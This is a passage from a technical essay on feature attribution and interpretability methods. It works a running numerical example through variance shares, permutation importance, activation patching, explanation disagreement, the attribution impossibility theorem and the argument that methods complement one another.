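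In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the randomisation test with another test of explanations, in which they blurred the regions each method marked as important and measured how much the classifier's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this measure than plain gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three in the randomisation test.

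They gave two reasons for the discrepancy. First, a method that produced only random noise would get an excellent score on the test, because two maps of noise have almost nothing in common. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot either, so a faithful explanation should mark the lake as irrelevant both before and after randomisation. In networks where signals can bypass a layer, randomising that layer may barely change even the output.

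Researchers have since modified the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that averages out noise and another that avoids comparing maps for similarity. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, also measures how closely each explanation resembles the input. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out a similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only alongside other evidence, which is reasonable because an accurate method can fail the test and a useless one can pass.

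### Shares of variance

All the gradient methods above are local. Variance-based sensitivity analysis instead describes how the output varies over a population, and usually reports two numbers for each feature. The first-order share is the fraction of the output's variance that we would expect to eliminate by learning that feature alone:

Sⱼ = Var(E[f | Xⱼ]) / Var(f)

The total share is the fraction that we would expect to remain if we knew every feature except that one:

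Tⱼ = E[Var(f | all features except Xⱼ)] / Var(f)

These shares are also called Sobol indices. To calculate them for the running example, we first need the variance of f. The term 3·X1·X2 has a variance of 9. Since X4 is X3 plus independent noise with variance 1, the rest of the formula equals 3·X3 plus twice that noise, so its variance is 9 + 4 = 13. The variance of f is therefore 22.

Learning X1 alone does not change the expected output, so its first-order share is 0. If we know everything except X1, the term 3·X1·X2 still has a variance of 9, so the total share of X1 is 9/22, or 41%. Both shares are the same for X2.

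Learning X3 changes the expected output to 3·X3, which has a variance of 9, or 41% of 22. But once we know X4, the variance left in X3 averages only about 0.45, which gives a total share of 2%. For X4, the expected output has a variance of about 12.55, and the variance left once we know the other inputs is 4.

| Share of the variance of f | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0% | 0% | 41% | 57% |
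| Total | 41% | 41% | 2% | 18% |

The ranking reverses for two reasons. First-order shares leave out interactions, including the one between X1 and X2. They also include variance that a feature explains through its correlation with other features. Most of X3's 41% arises because cases with X3 = +1 tend to have a high X4, and the total share removes this overlap.

When features are independent, a feature's first-order and total shares of variance differ only because of interactions. We can then split the function into parts that involve one feature, two features and so on, and the variances of these parts add up to the variance of the output. A feature's first-order share includes only the part that involves it alone, while its total share includes every part that involves it, so the total share cannot be smaller. According to *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022), a large first-order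 share indicates that a feature is important, and a small total share indicates that it is not.

That reading is unreliable when features are correlated. X3 has a large first-order share but a small total share, so it would count as both important and unimportant. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) explains that correlated features make the parts of the function correlated too, so their variances no longer sum to the total variance. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) notes that an interaction's contribution can even be negative, which makes the shares hard to interpret.

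One remedy is to treat correlated features as a group. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), which uses these measures to find which decisions in a data analysis most affect its result, defines both kinds of share for groups as well as single decisions. In the running example, X3 and X4 together have a share of 13/22, or 59%, and X1 and X2 together have 41%. Both definitions give the same shares because the two groups are independent and do not interact. However, the group shares no longer distinguish X3 from X4.

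### How permutation importance measures variance

Permutation importance and the total share have a simple mathematical relationship. If the model is perfect, as in the running example, and we use squared error, permutation importance is the average squared change in the prediction:

PIⱼ = E[(f(Xⱼ′, other features) − f(Xⱼ, other features))²]

Here Xⱼ′ is the shuffled value. If Xⱼ is independent of the other features, then for any fixed values of those features, Xⱼ and Xⱼ′ are two independent draws from the same distribution. The average squared difference between two such draws of any quantity is twice its variance. Averaging over the other features gives

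PIⱼ = 2 · E[Var(f | other features)] = 2 · Var(f) · Tⱼ

For X1 this is 2 · 22 · 9/22 = 18, the score that permutation gave.

The derivation also works for correlated features if we use conditional permutation, which makes Xⱼ and Xⱼ′ independent draws from the distribution of Xⱼ given the other features. The result is 2 · 0.45 = 0.9 for X3 and 2 · 4 = 8 for X4, matching the earlier scores. Retraining without a feature gives half as much, which is exactly Var(f) · Tⱼ.

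*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) proves that the total share has several equivalent forms. An analyst can compute it by comparing two models, by redrawing a feature in one model, or from the drop in the proportion of variance explained. These procedures estimate the same quantity, although the usual classifications put them in different categories. Their agreement on a large data set therefore shows that the calculations worked, but adds little independent evidence about the feature.

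Plain permutation of a correlated feature mixes the total share with other things. *MDA for random forests* (2021) splits the score into three parts. The first is the variance in the prediction that remains when the other features are known. The second is the variance that the shuffled feature produces, since it no longer has to fit the others. The third comes from the difference between the average prediction before and after shuffling, for given values of the other features. In the running example the parts are:

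| Part of the permutation score | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance with the original feature | 9 | 9 | 0.45 | 4 |
| Variance with the shuffled feature | 9 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Squared shift in the average prediction | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 4 |
| Permutation importance | 18 | 18 | 2 | 16 |

Only the first row measures the information that a feature adds to the others. For X4 it accounts for a quarter of the score.

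Sensitivity analysts used this kind of replacement before it became common in machine learning. Borgonovo and colleagues trace the formula for the total share, which takes half the average squared change in the output, to work by Jansen in 1999, two years before Breiman's paper on random forests.

### A bound from derivatives

Derivatives describe single inputs, but we can square them and average over the population to get a global measure. Sobol' and Kucherenko studied such measures in 2009. They are useful because a function cannot vary much unless it slopes somewhere, which leads to an inequality:

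Var(f) · Tⱼ ≤ Cⱼ · E[(∂f/∂Xⱼ)²]

The constant Cⱼ depends on the distribution of Xⱼ. For a normal distribution it is the variance, and for a uniform distribution between a and b it is (b − a)²/π². The inequality requires independent features and a function without jumps in Xⱼ. Cⱼ must also be finite, which rules out distributions with gaps between their possible values.

For X1, the mean squared derivative is 9 and the constant is 1, so the bound is 9. This equals the actual variance because the function is linear in X1. X4 is correlated with X3, but we can apply the inequality to the distribution of X4 given X3, which is normal with variance 1. The derivative is always 2, so the bound is 4, which also equals the actual variance.

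The bound can also be far too high. Adding the ripple raises the mean squared derivative for X1 from 9 to 59, but raises the variance only from 9 to 9.005. A feature with a small mean squared derivative therefore has little influence on the variance, but a feature with a large one may also have little. This makes the measure suitable for screening out unimportant features, especially in neural networks, where derivatives are quick to compute.

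The conditions fail for X2, which is always +1 or −1. The formula's derivative with respect to X2, 3·X1, describes the effect of moving X2 slightly away from one of these values, which never happens. The mean square of this derivative is 9, which happens to equal the variance that X2 accounts for. Network C, which uses 3·X1 when X2 is above 0 and −3·X1 otherwise, gives the same output as the formula in every possible case, so X2 still accounts for a variance of 9. But the network's derivative with respect to X2 is 0 at both +1 and −1. Data that contain only those two values cannot determine the derivative, so an analyst should instead compare the outputs at +1 and −1.

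### Features that a model uses without benefit

Permutation importance equals twice the variance only if the model is perfect. A real model, which we can call g, may respond to a feature in ways that do not help it predict. For independent features and squared error, the permutation importance on held-out data is then

PIⱼ = 2 · E[Cov(Y, g | other features)]

The covariance measures how much the outcome and the prediction rise and fall together as Xⱼ varies. Sensitivity depends instead on the variance of the prediction, which is positive whenever the prediction varies with Xⱼ.

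Suppose we add a fifth feature, X5, to the running example. X5 is standard normal and unrelated to the outcome or the other features. By chance, it matched some of the noise in a small training set, so the trained model is f + 2·X5. The model's derivative with respect to X5 is 2, the same as for X4, and X5 accounts for 4 of the 26 units of variance in the model's output, or 15%.

On held-out data, the average squared error is 5, of which 1 comes from ε and 4 from X5. After we shuffle X5, the error is still 5, because the shuffled values are as irrelevant as the original ones and add just as much error. The permutation importance of X5 is therefore 0. If we retrained without X5 and recovered f, the error would fall to 1.

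The networks that Adebayo and colleagues trained on shuffled labels are an extreme case. They matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new images. Their outputs depended on the pixels, but shuffling a pixel's values among new images could hardly have made their accuracy worse.

Fumagalli and colleagues therefore distinguish a feature's importance for a model's predictions from its importance for the model's performance. If the model above decides on loans, the lender can correctly conclude from the permutation score of X5 that X5 does not improve accuracy. X5 can still affect applicants, since two people who differ only in X5 can receive different decisions. A sensitivity measure would reveal this effect but, because it does not use the outcomes, could not show that the effect is spurious.

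### Activation patching

Researchers who study the inside of a network also choose between changing something and taking a derivative. Activation patching changes one activation at a time, using a value from another run of the same model. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
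2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record how much higher it scores "Paris" than "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation of one component with the saved one.
4. Record how much the difference between the two scores changes.

A large change shows that this component carries information that affects the choice of city. Unlike a successful probe, this result is evidence that the network uses the information. But each component needs its own run, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words.

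Attribution patching is a faster approximation that uses the gradient. If a is the activation in the second prompt and a′ is the saved one, then

change in output ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂(output)/∂a

The derivative comes from the second prompt. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once, so researchers often use these estimates to search for circuits.

The approximation has the same weakness as a plain gradient. Recall that network B computes 3·X1·X2 as ¾·(X1 + X2)² − ¾·(X1 − X2)². Let the saved run use our x = (1, −1, 1, 2), where the output is 2, and let the other run use (1, 1, 1, 2), where it is 8. We patch each sum before the network squares it:

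| Activation | Original value | Patched value | Actual change in output | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 + X2 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| X1 − X2 | 0 | 2 | −3 | 0 |

The square is flat at 0, so the gradient estimate misses the effect of X1 − X2 and doubles the effect of X1 + X2. Averaging the derivative between the original and patched values, as integrated gradients do, gives −3 for both. Researchers can also use the quick estimates to shortlist components to patch directly, but a component with a false estimate of 0 would be left out.

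Direct patching measures the actual change, but it can put the network into a state that no real input produces. When we patch X1 − X2, the network has X1 + X2 = 2 and X1 − X2 = 2. This would require X1 = 2 and X2 = 0, but X2 is never 0. The formula does give 5 at that point, but a trained network might never have learned to handle such a state, just as it might not have learned to handle a shuffled input.

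## Why methods disagree about the same model

In the running example, X2 has a gradient of 3 and a Shapley value of −1.5 at x = (1, −1, 1, 2), and its partial dependence curve is flat. An analyst who saw only these results could not tell whether X2 raised the prediction, lowered it or did nothing. All three results are correct, and the analyst could see why they differ by reading the example's formula, which would not be possible with a trained network.

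### How often it happens

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all said the methods' numbers were not comparable, since LIME returns coefficients and SHAP returns shares of a prediction. By disagreement, they meant that two methods chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave the same feature opposite signs.

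The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share. Three stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign or both. The fifth measure is the rank correlation, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. The sixth is the fraction of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. At our x, the gradient is (−3, 3, 1, 2) and the Shapley values are (−1.5, −1.5, 1, 4). The signs match for three of the four features. When the features are ranked by absolute value, the order matches for four of the six pairs and the rank correlation is 0.33.

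On four data sets, Krishna et al. compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values from a model's outputs), plain gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients. For a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants.

Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The running example shows the same pattern. Gradient times input gives (−3, −3, 1, 4) and integrated gradients give (−1.5, −1.5, 1, 4), so they rank the features identically. Both have a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the plain gradient. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions, so a disagreement between them does not show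 that either method is faulty.

Agreement was worse for a news classifier, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. These two figures are not directly comparable because LIME and KernelSHAP scored large segments of each image, while the gradient methods scored single pixels.

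Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or recency, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Judging by intuition is risky because it favours explanations that make a model look sensible, and it would have counted against the LIME explanation that showed the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting". Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measures such as faithfulness.

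*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reports the same problem in a combination of five models trained on a data set of 32,581 loan applications. Pratama and Tseng ranked the 17 features by SHAP and by LIME. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, but the top-three lists shared only one. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, came eleventh under SHAP. The two rankings of the eight shared features were too weakly correlated to distinguish from chance. Pratama and Tseng averaged SHAP over 100 applicants and LIME over 50, so some of the difference may come from the samples.

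A single method can also give different results when its settings change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, describes earlier work in which researchers covered parts of an image with a grey square. Changing the size of the square changed which regions the heatmap highlighted.

### Three choices behind an explanation

Fumagalli and colleagues explain many of these differences by describing an explanation method as a series of three choices.

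**Masking** determines what replaces a feature that the method treats as absent. The replacement may be a fixed value, a random draw from the population (marginal masking), or a random draw given the values of the known features (conditional masking). The model's average output over these replacements is F_S(x), where S is the set of known features.

**Behaviour** is the quantity to explain. For a single prediction, the value function v(S) is F_S(x). For sensitivity, v(S) is the variance of F_S across the population. For performance, v(S) is the negative average loss of F_S, so that higher is better.

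**Interaction** is how much of a joint effect each feature receives. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three amounts:

- The pure effect, v({i}) − v(∅), adds feature i when no other feature is known, so it leaves interactions out.
- The full effect, v(all) − v(all except i), removes feature i when all the others are known, so it includes every interaction in full.
- The partial effect is the Shapley value, which splits each interaction equally among the features involved.

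Most of the methods in the earlier sections fit this scheme:

| Method | Masking | Behaviour | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering part of an image | fixed value | one prediction | full |
| Partial dependence | marginal | one prediction | pure |
| Marginal Shapley values | marginal | one prediction | partial |
| First-order share of variance | conditional | variance | pure |
| Total share of variance | conditional | variance | full |
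| Plain permutation importance | marginal | error | full |
| Conditional permutation importance | conditional | error | full |

Partial dependence is a global method, but subtracting the average prediction from the height of its curve at one value gives the pure effect for any case with that value. The scheme matches permutation importance only up to a factor. Because it averages the masked predictions before measuring the error, its scores in the running example are exactly half the permutation scores.

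Changing the behaviour changes the question, which is why X5 in the previous section could have a share of the variance but no permutation importance. Masking and interaction choices are harder to notice, since two methods can both claim to show how much a feature contributed to the same prediction. These are the possible answers for our x:

| Masking and interactions | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
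| Marginal, pure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Marginal, partial | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Marginal, full | −3 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| Conditional, pure | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.96 |
| Conditional, partial | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.52 | 3.48 |
| Conditional, full | −3 | −3 | 0.04 | 2 |

For X1 and X2, only how a method handles the interaction matters, because these features are independent of everything else. X3's contribution ranges from almost nothing to 3, depending on when its value is learned. Learning X3 = 1 first raises the expected prediction by 3, because it also suggests a high X4. Learning it last adds almost nothing, because X4 = 2 has already made X3 = 1 nearly certain.

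These choices can even reverse the sign of a feature's effect in a real model. Fumagalli and colleagues gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" to a language model trained to judge film reviews. The pure effect of "but" was negative, while its partial and full effects were positive. The word suggests a complaint on its own but signals coming praise when it follows "bad".

Conditional masking can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Fumagalli and colleagues simulated four features and an outcome that depended on three of them. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, the conditional pure effect of the irrelevant feature was as large as those of the other three. Every feature's full effect was small because the other three could nearly replace it. An auditor who saw only the pure effects could wrongly conclude that the model uses the irrelevant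 feature.

The scheme leaves out counterfactual explanations and only partly covers LIME, which also weights altered copies of the input by their distance from it. Gradients are related to the scheme, but they measure how fast an effect changes rather than its size. Masking and interactions therefore cannot explain all the disagreements that Krishna and colleagues found.

### Regions where explanations agree

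If a model has no interactions and its features are independent, the pure, partial and full effects are equal, and marginal and conditional masking give the same results. Herbinger and colleagues designed GRANITE to find parts of the data where this is nearly true. They count two explanations as disagreeing only if they measure the same behaviour but differ in how they mask features or handle interactions, and they prove where such differences come from.

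The first theorem concerns explanations with the same masking. For feature i, their difference is

Σ w_S · Δ(S)

where the sum runs over every group S that contains i and at least one other feature. Δ(S) is the part of the value function that belongs to the group jointly and to no smaller group within it. The weight w_S is 1 between full and pure effects, and 1/|S| between partial and pure effects. At our x, Δ is −3 for X1 and X2, so the full effect of X1 is 3 below its pure effect and the Shapley value is 1.5 below.

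Under conditional masking, Δ is also −2.96 for X3 and X4, although the formula only adds them. The two features share much of their information, so their joint value is less than the sum of their separate values. In this setting, an "interaction" in the explanation does not prove that the model contains one.

A second theorem links local and global disagreement. If the features are independent, the average squared difference between full and pure effects on single predictions, summed over the features, equals the summed difference between their total and first-order variances. For X1, the local difference is 3·X1·X2, whose mean square is 9, matching the gap between X1's total variance of 9 and its first-order variance of 0. A large gap between total and first-order variance is therefore a sign that explanations of single predictions will conflict too.

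The third theorem compares marginal and conditional masking of a single prediction. Their difference comes entirely from the weights

w = (density given the known features) / (density in the population)

which equal 1 everywhere when the features are independent. Suppose only X4 = 2 is known. The weight is 0.982/0.5 = 1.96 for X3 = +1 and 0.018/0.5 = 0.04 for X3 = −1. The expected prediction is 5 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the marginal average is 4 and the conditional average is ½·(1.96·5 + 0.04·3), or about 4.96.

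GRANITE searches for regions in much the same way as an algorithm grows a decision tree:

1. Choose two explanation methods and measure how far apart their attributions are, summed over features and averaged over cases.
2. Try splitting the data at different values of each feature. In each part, recompute both explanations using only cases from that part for masking.
3. Keep the split that most reduces the disagreement.
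4. Repeat within each part up to a maximum depth, and then undo any splits that achieved too little.

In the running example, splitting on X2 removes the interaction and splitting on X3 removes the dependence. The table gives the range of answers at our x across the six combinations of masking and interactions:

| Cases used for comparison | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | −3 to 0 | −3 to 0 | 0.04 to 3 | 2 to 4.96 |
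| X2 = −1 | −3 | 0 | 0.04 to 3 | 2 to 4.96 |
| X3 = +1 | −3 to 0 | −3 to 0 | 0 | 2 |
| X2 = −1 and X3 = +1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row all six combinations agree, but they make a narrower comparison, between x and the average case that has X2 = −1 and X3 = +1. The prediction for that case is 3, so the attributions add up to 2 − 3 = −1. X2 and X3 get 0 because they do not vary within the region. To see that X2 matters, an analyst has to compare regions and notice that the slope for X1 is −3 in one and +3 in another.

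Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bicycle rentals. For a model made of boosted decision trees, these percentages of the original disagreement remained:

| Methods compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curves and partial dependence | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Permutation importance and its pure version | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Partial dependence and its conditional version | 36% | 16% | 11% |
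| Plain and conditional permutation importance | 26% | 6% | 3% |

Neural networks and random forests gave similar results. The regions themselves were also informative; one set, for example, separated working days from days off.

The method works best when effects change abruptly. X2 has only two values, so one split removes its interaction. If X2 followed a normal distribution with variance 1, a split at 0 would leave 36% of the squared disagreement over the interaction, and even the best four regions on X2 would leave 12%. With many smooth interactions, the analyst may need so many regions that the explanation becomes hard to read.

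Agreement between two methods within a region shows that the split worked, because the theorems guarantee agreement wherever interactions and dependence disappear. It does not confirm that either method was reliable before the split.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even a method that everyone accepted might not answer a user's question. Suppose an applicant wants to know whether raising X4 slightly above 2 would raise the prediction. X4's attribution is 4, which seems to suggest that it would.

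We can replace the term 2·X4 with one that rises steadily from 0 at X4 = 0 to 5 at X4 = 1.5, then falls by 2 for each further unit. At X4 = 2 the new term is 4, the same as the old one. With a baseline of 0, Shapley values and integrated gradients still give X4 an attribution of 4, even though raising X4 from 2 now lowers the prediction.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties:

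- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values have both properties. Conditional Shapley values lack the second when features are correlated. The formula adds X3 as a separate term, which would get an attribution of 1 on its own, but its conditional Shapley value is 1.52.

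The theorem considers a user who wants to distinguish two ways the model might respond as one feature varies within a set distance of its current value, such as rising or falling. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule to it. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside this interval, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in either way inside the interval and follow almost any simple piecewise linear shape outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. Then, for every possible rule,

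specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the rule's lowest success rate over all models with one behaviour, and specificity is its lowest over all models with the other. No rule achieves a better combination than a coin toss, which achieves 0.5 for both. For instance, if a rule correctly identifies every falling model, it always misclassifies some rising model. The proof shows that, for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model has that behaviour and receives that attribution.

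The theorem therefore implies that, without further knowledge of the model, a complete and linear attribution cannot reliably show how the prediction would respond to a change in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near 0 to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured outcome. The theorem does not show that such attributions divide credit wrongly, or that they fail for every model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the theorem as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable conditions, which is a different and much broader claim.

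The theorem does not apply in some cases. If the model is linear, the attributions recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change, the plain gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, but it can mislead about larger changes, as the saturated model in the previous section showed.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained models, since a worst-case result might matter little in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They checked the predictions by changing the feature and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was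 close to chance on images.

One solution is to test the model directly by changing its inputs and measuring how the output changes. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve does this for one feature. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, one calculation puts it at about 20,000 runs to detect more than 90% of the models that respond to the watermark, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a minimum size for the response and a limit on how sharply the output can change.

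### Equally accurate models, different attributions

Attributions can also differ when the method stays the same but an equally accurate model replaces the original. Suppose a lender approves applicants when the model's output is above 0. The best linear approximation to the running example is X3 + 2·X4, since no linear formula can capture 3·X1·X2. At our x, the original model returns 2 and the linear one returns 5, so both approve the applicant. The Shapley values are (−1.5, −1.5, 1, 4) for the original and (0, 0, 1, 4) for the linear model.

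In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured such differences on 24 data sets, using four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression. Thackshanaramana kept only the test cases that all five models put in the same class, then compared the SHAP rankings for every pair of models. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

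The differences often affected the top-ranked features. One data set recorded whether people had a high income. Among 200 people whom a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression classified alike, 99.5% had at least one feature that was in the top three for one model but not the other. The tree model's top features were usually marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore investigate the logistic regression and clear the tree model.

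In this study, two models make "the same prediction" if they predict the same class, even if one gives a person a 51% chance of a high income and the other gives 99%. SHAP explains the score, so the explanations can differ when the scores do. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and a sampling algorithm for the logistic regression, which may account for some of the difference in explanations.

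Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model is the main cause. In a controlled test, two boosted-tree models with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.369 between a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression. But with default settings, changing the seed has little or no effect on a boosted-tree model, so the two were probably identical. In another test, pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, barely above the 0.509 between a neural network and a tree-based model. The type of model matters, but retraining a neural network can matter nearly as much.

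Correlated features, like interactions, can make equally accurate models differ. In Pratama and Tseng's loan data, the interest rate and a record of past default were among the strongest features in a logistic regression. In their combined model they ranked twelfth and sixteenth of 17, because the lender's own loan grade already reflected both. The logistic regression was less accurate, but correlation can have the same effect on models that predict equally well. For example, one model might use only a temperature column in Celsius, and another only the same temperature in Fahrenheit. The two models would agree on every real case, but marginal Shapley values would give all the credit to the Celsius column in the first and to the Fahrenheit column in the second.

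An applicant needs an explanation of the model that made the decision, even if another model would have a different explanation. When a scientist finds that equally accurate models rely on different features, predictive accuracy alone cannot show which of those features matter in the world.

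## The argument that methods complement one another

Most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed applied several methods to the same prediction. Whether this helped depends on how they used the results. They could use each method for a different question (complementing), apply several methods to the same question and treat agreement as evidence (corroboration), or merge the results into one number (averaging).

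At x = (1, −1, 1, 2), X2 has a Shapley value of −1.5 and a gradient of 3. These results are complementary, since X2's low value lowers the prediction and a small increase in X2 would raise it. The signs can differ because the Shapley value measures X2's contribution to the prediction, while the gradient measures the prediction's slope with respect to X2. An analyst looking for corroboration would mistake this difference for a contradiction. Averaging the two values gives 0.75, which is neither a contribution nor a slope.

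The ecologist Richard Levins drew a similar distinction for mathematical models of nature. He argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that a satisfactory theory is usually a cluster of models. Some are alternatives that describe the same phenomena, so a result they agree on has some added support. Others are complementary and deal with different aspects of a problem.

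### The premises

The case for complementing runs as follows:

1. Every interpretation method leaves out something about the model.
2. Some other method keeps what the first leaves out.
3. The user can tell which question each method answers.
4. Therefore several methods together bring the user closer to understanding the model than one does.

The argument that methods complement one another assumes that knowing more true things about a model amounts to understanding it better, which needs a separate argument. The methods don't have to agree for the argument to hold, and combining them may still not give complete understanding.

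### What methods leave out

A method leaves something out if two different models can receive the same explanation. Compare the running example with the linear model

−1.5·X1 + 1.5·X2 + X3 + 2·X4

At our x, both models predict 2 and have the same Shapley values, (−1.5, −1.5, 1, 4). But raising X1 by one unit lowers the prediction by 3 in the running example and by 1.5 in the linear model, a difference no one could detect from the Shapley values.

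An explanation is also meant to leave things out. Levins imagined a biologist who tries to copy nature in full, with perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters to measure. Even if someone could solve the equations, he wrote, the result "would have no meaning for us." Biologists therefore have to give up some generality, realism or precision, and they differ in which they give up.

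The premise has exceptions. The coefficients of a straight line fully describe the function it computes. A method can also leave out more than another while keeping nothing that the other lacks. For example, a partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves for every case, so adding it to them may make the picture clearer but gives the analyst no new information. Levins (1993) makes the corresponding point about models in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, arguing that a poor model can often improve in every respect at once and that trade-offs begin only when no such improvement is left.

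### What another method restores

The gradient distinguishes the two models above, providing the information that the first method left out. It is (−3, 3, 1, 2) for the running example and (−1.5, 1.5, 1, 2) for the linear one.

Global scores also have to be supplemented with other methods. The permutation importance of X1 is 18 in the running example, and it would still be 18 if the model contained 3·X1 instead of 3·X1·X2. ICE curves distinguish the two models, because every curve rises with 3·X1, while half of them fall with 3·X1·X2. Levins describes the same problem with summary quantities in ecology. An environment can be uncertain for a species because it varies over time, is patchy or produces little food. A theory that uses only "uncertainty" cannot identify the cause, so ecologists also need more detailed models.

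However, an analyst's set of methods may not include one that reveals what the others miss. Networks A and B compute the same function by different steps, so methods that examine only outputs cannot tell them apart. An analyst who runs LIME, SHAP, partial dependence and permutation importance will miss the difference with all four. Methods are more likely to fill each other's gaps if they differ in the access they need, the way they mask features and the range of inputs they cover. Even then, the analyst may not know what is still missing.

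### Whether users know what they are reading

The premise about the user is the weakest of the three. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, most participants who had encountered disagreements between methods either relied on rules of thumb or could not resolve them. People who knew that two methods answered different questions would not have had to choose between them.

Adding a second method can do harm if the user misreads what it measures. Suppose a user correctly learns from the gradient that raising X2 would raise the prediction, then sees that X2 has a Shapley value of −1.5 and concludes that raising it would lower the prediction. The user now understands the model less well than before, although both numbers are correct. Names don't help much, since the two versions of TreeSHAP produce different numbers that are both called "SHAP values".

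Better labels would make the premise easier to meet. A label that listed Fumagalli and colleagues' three choices (how a method masks features, which behaviour it explains and how it treats interactions) would give readers most of the information they need. For LIME the label should also include the kernel width, and for integrated gradients the baseline. So the argument can work, but only for users who have this information and know how to use it.

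### What better understanding could mean

People can feel that they understand something when they don't, so philosophers have looked for signs of understanding that others can check. *Understanding Climate Change with Statistical Downscaling and Machine Learning* (Jebeile, Lam and Räz, 2020) uses five criteria to judge how well scientists understand the climate with the help of a model. We can adapt these criteria, though the paper doesn't, by treating the explanation as the model and the trained network as the thing it describes.

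| Criterion | Understanding the climate with a model | Understanding a network with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | Scientists can anticipate how the simulated climate responds to changes | The user can anticipate how the network responds to changes |
| Representational accuracy | The model captures the relevant physical processes | The explanation captures the steps the network computes |
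| Empirical accuracy | The model's outputs match observations | Predictions drawn from the explanation match the network's outputs |
| Physical consistency | The outputs fit physical laws and other background knowledge | The explanation fits what the user already knows about the network |
| Domain of validity | Scientists know where the model applies | The user knows which inputs the explanation covers |

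All five are matters of degree, and a second method may improve some without affecting others. Intelligibility depends on how many what-if questions a person can answer correctly. Someone with only the Shapley values for our x can't say what happens if X1 rises to 2, but with the ICE curve, 5 − 3t, they can answer that question for every value of X1. Neither result improves representational accuracy, because neither concerns the network's internal steps. Dividing the data into regions, as GRANITE does, mainly helps with the domain of validity.

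An explanation of a network has to be consistent with background knowledge about the network, not about the world. Otherwise a user would reject a true explanation whenever the network has learned something absurd.

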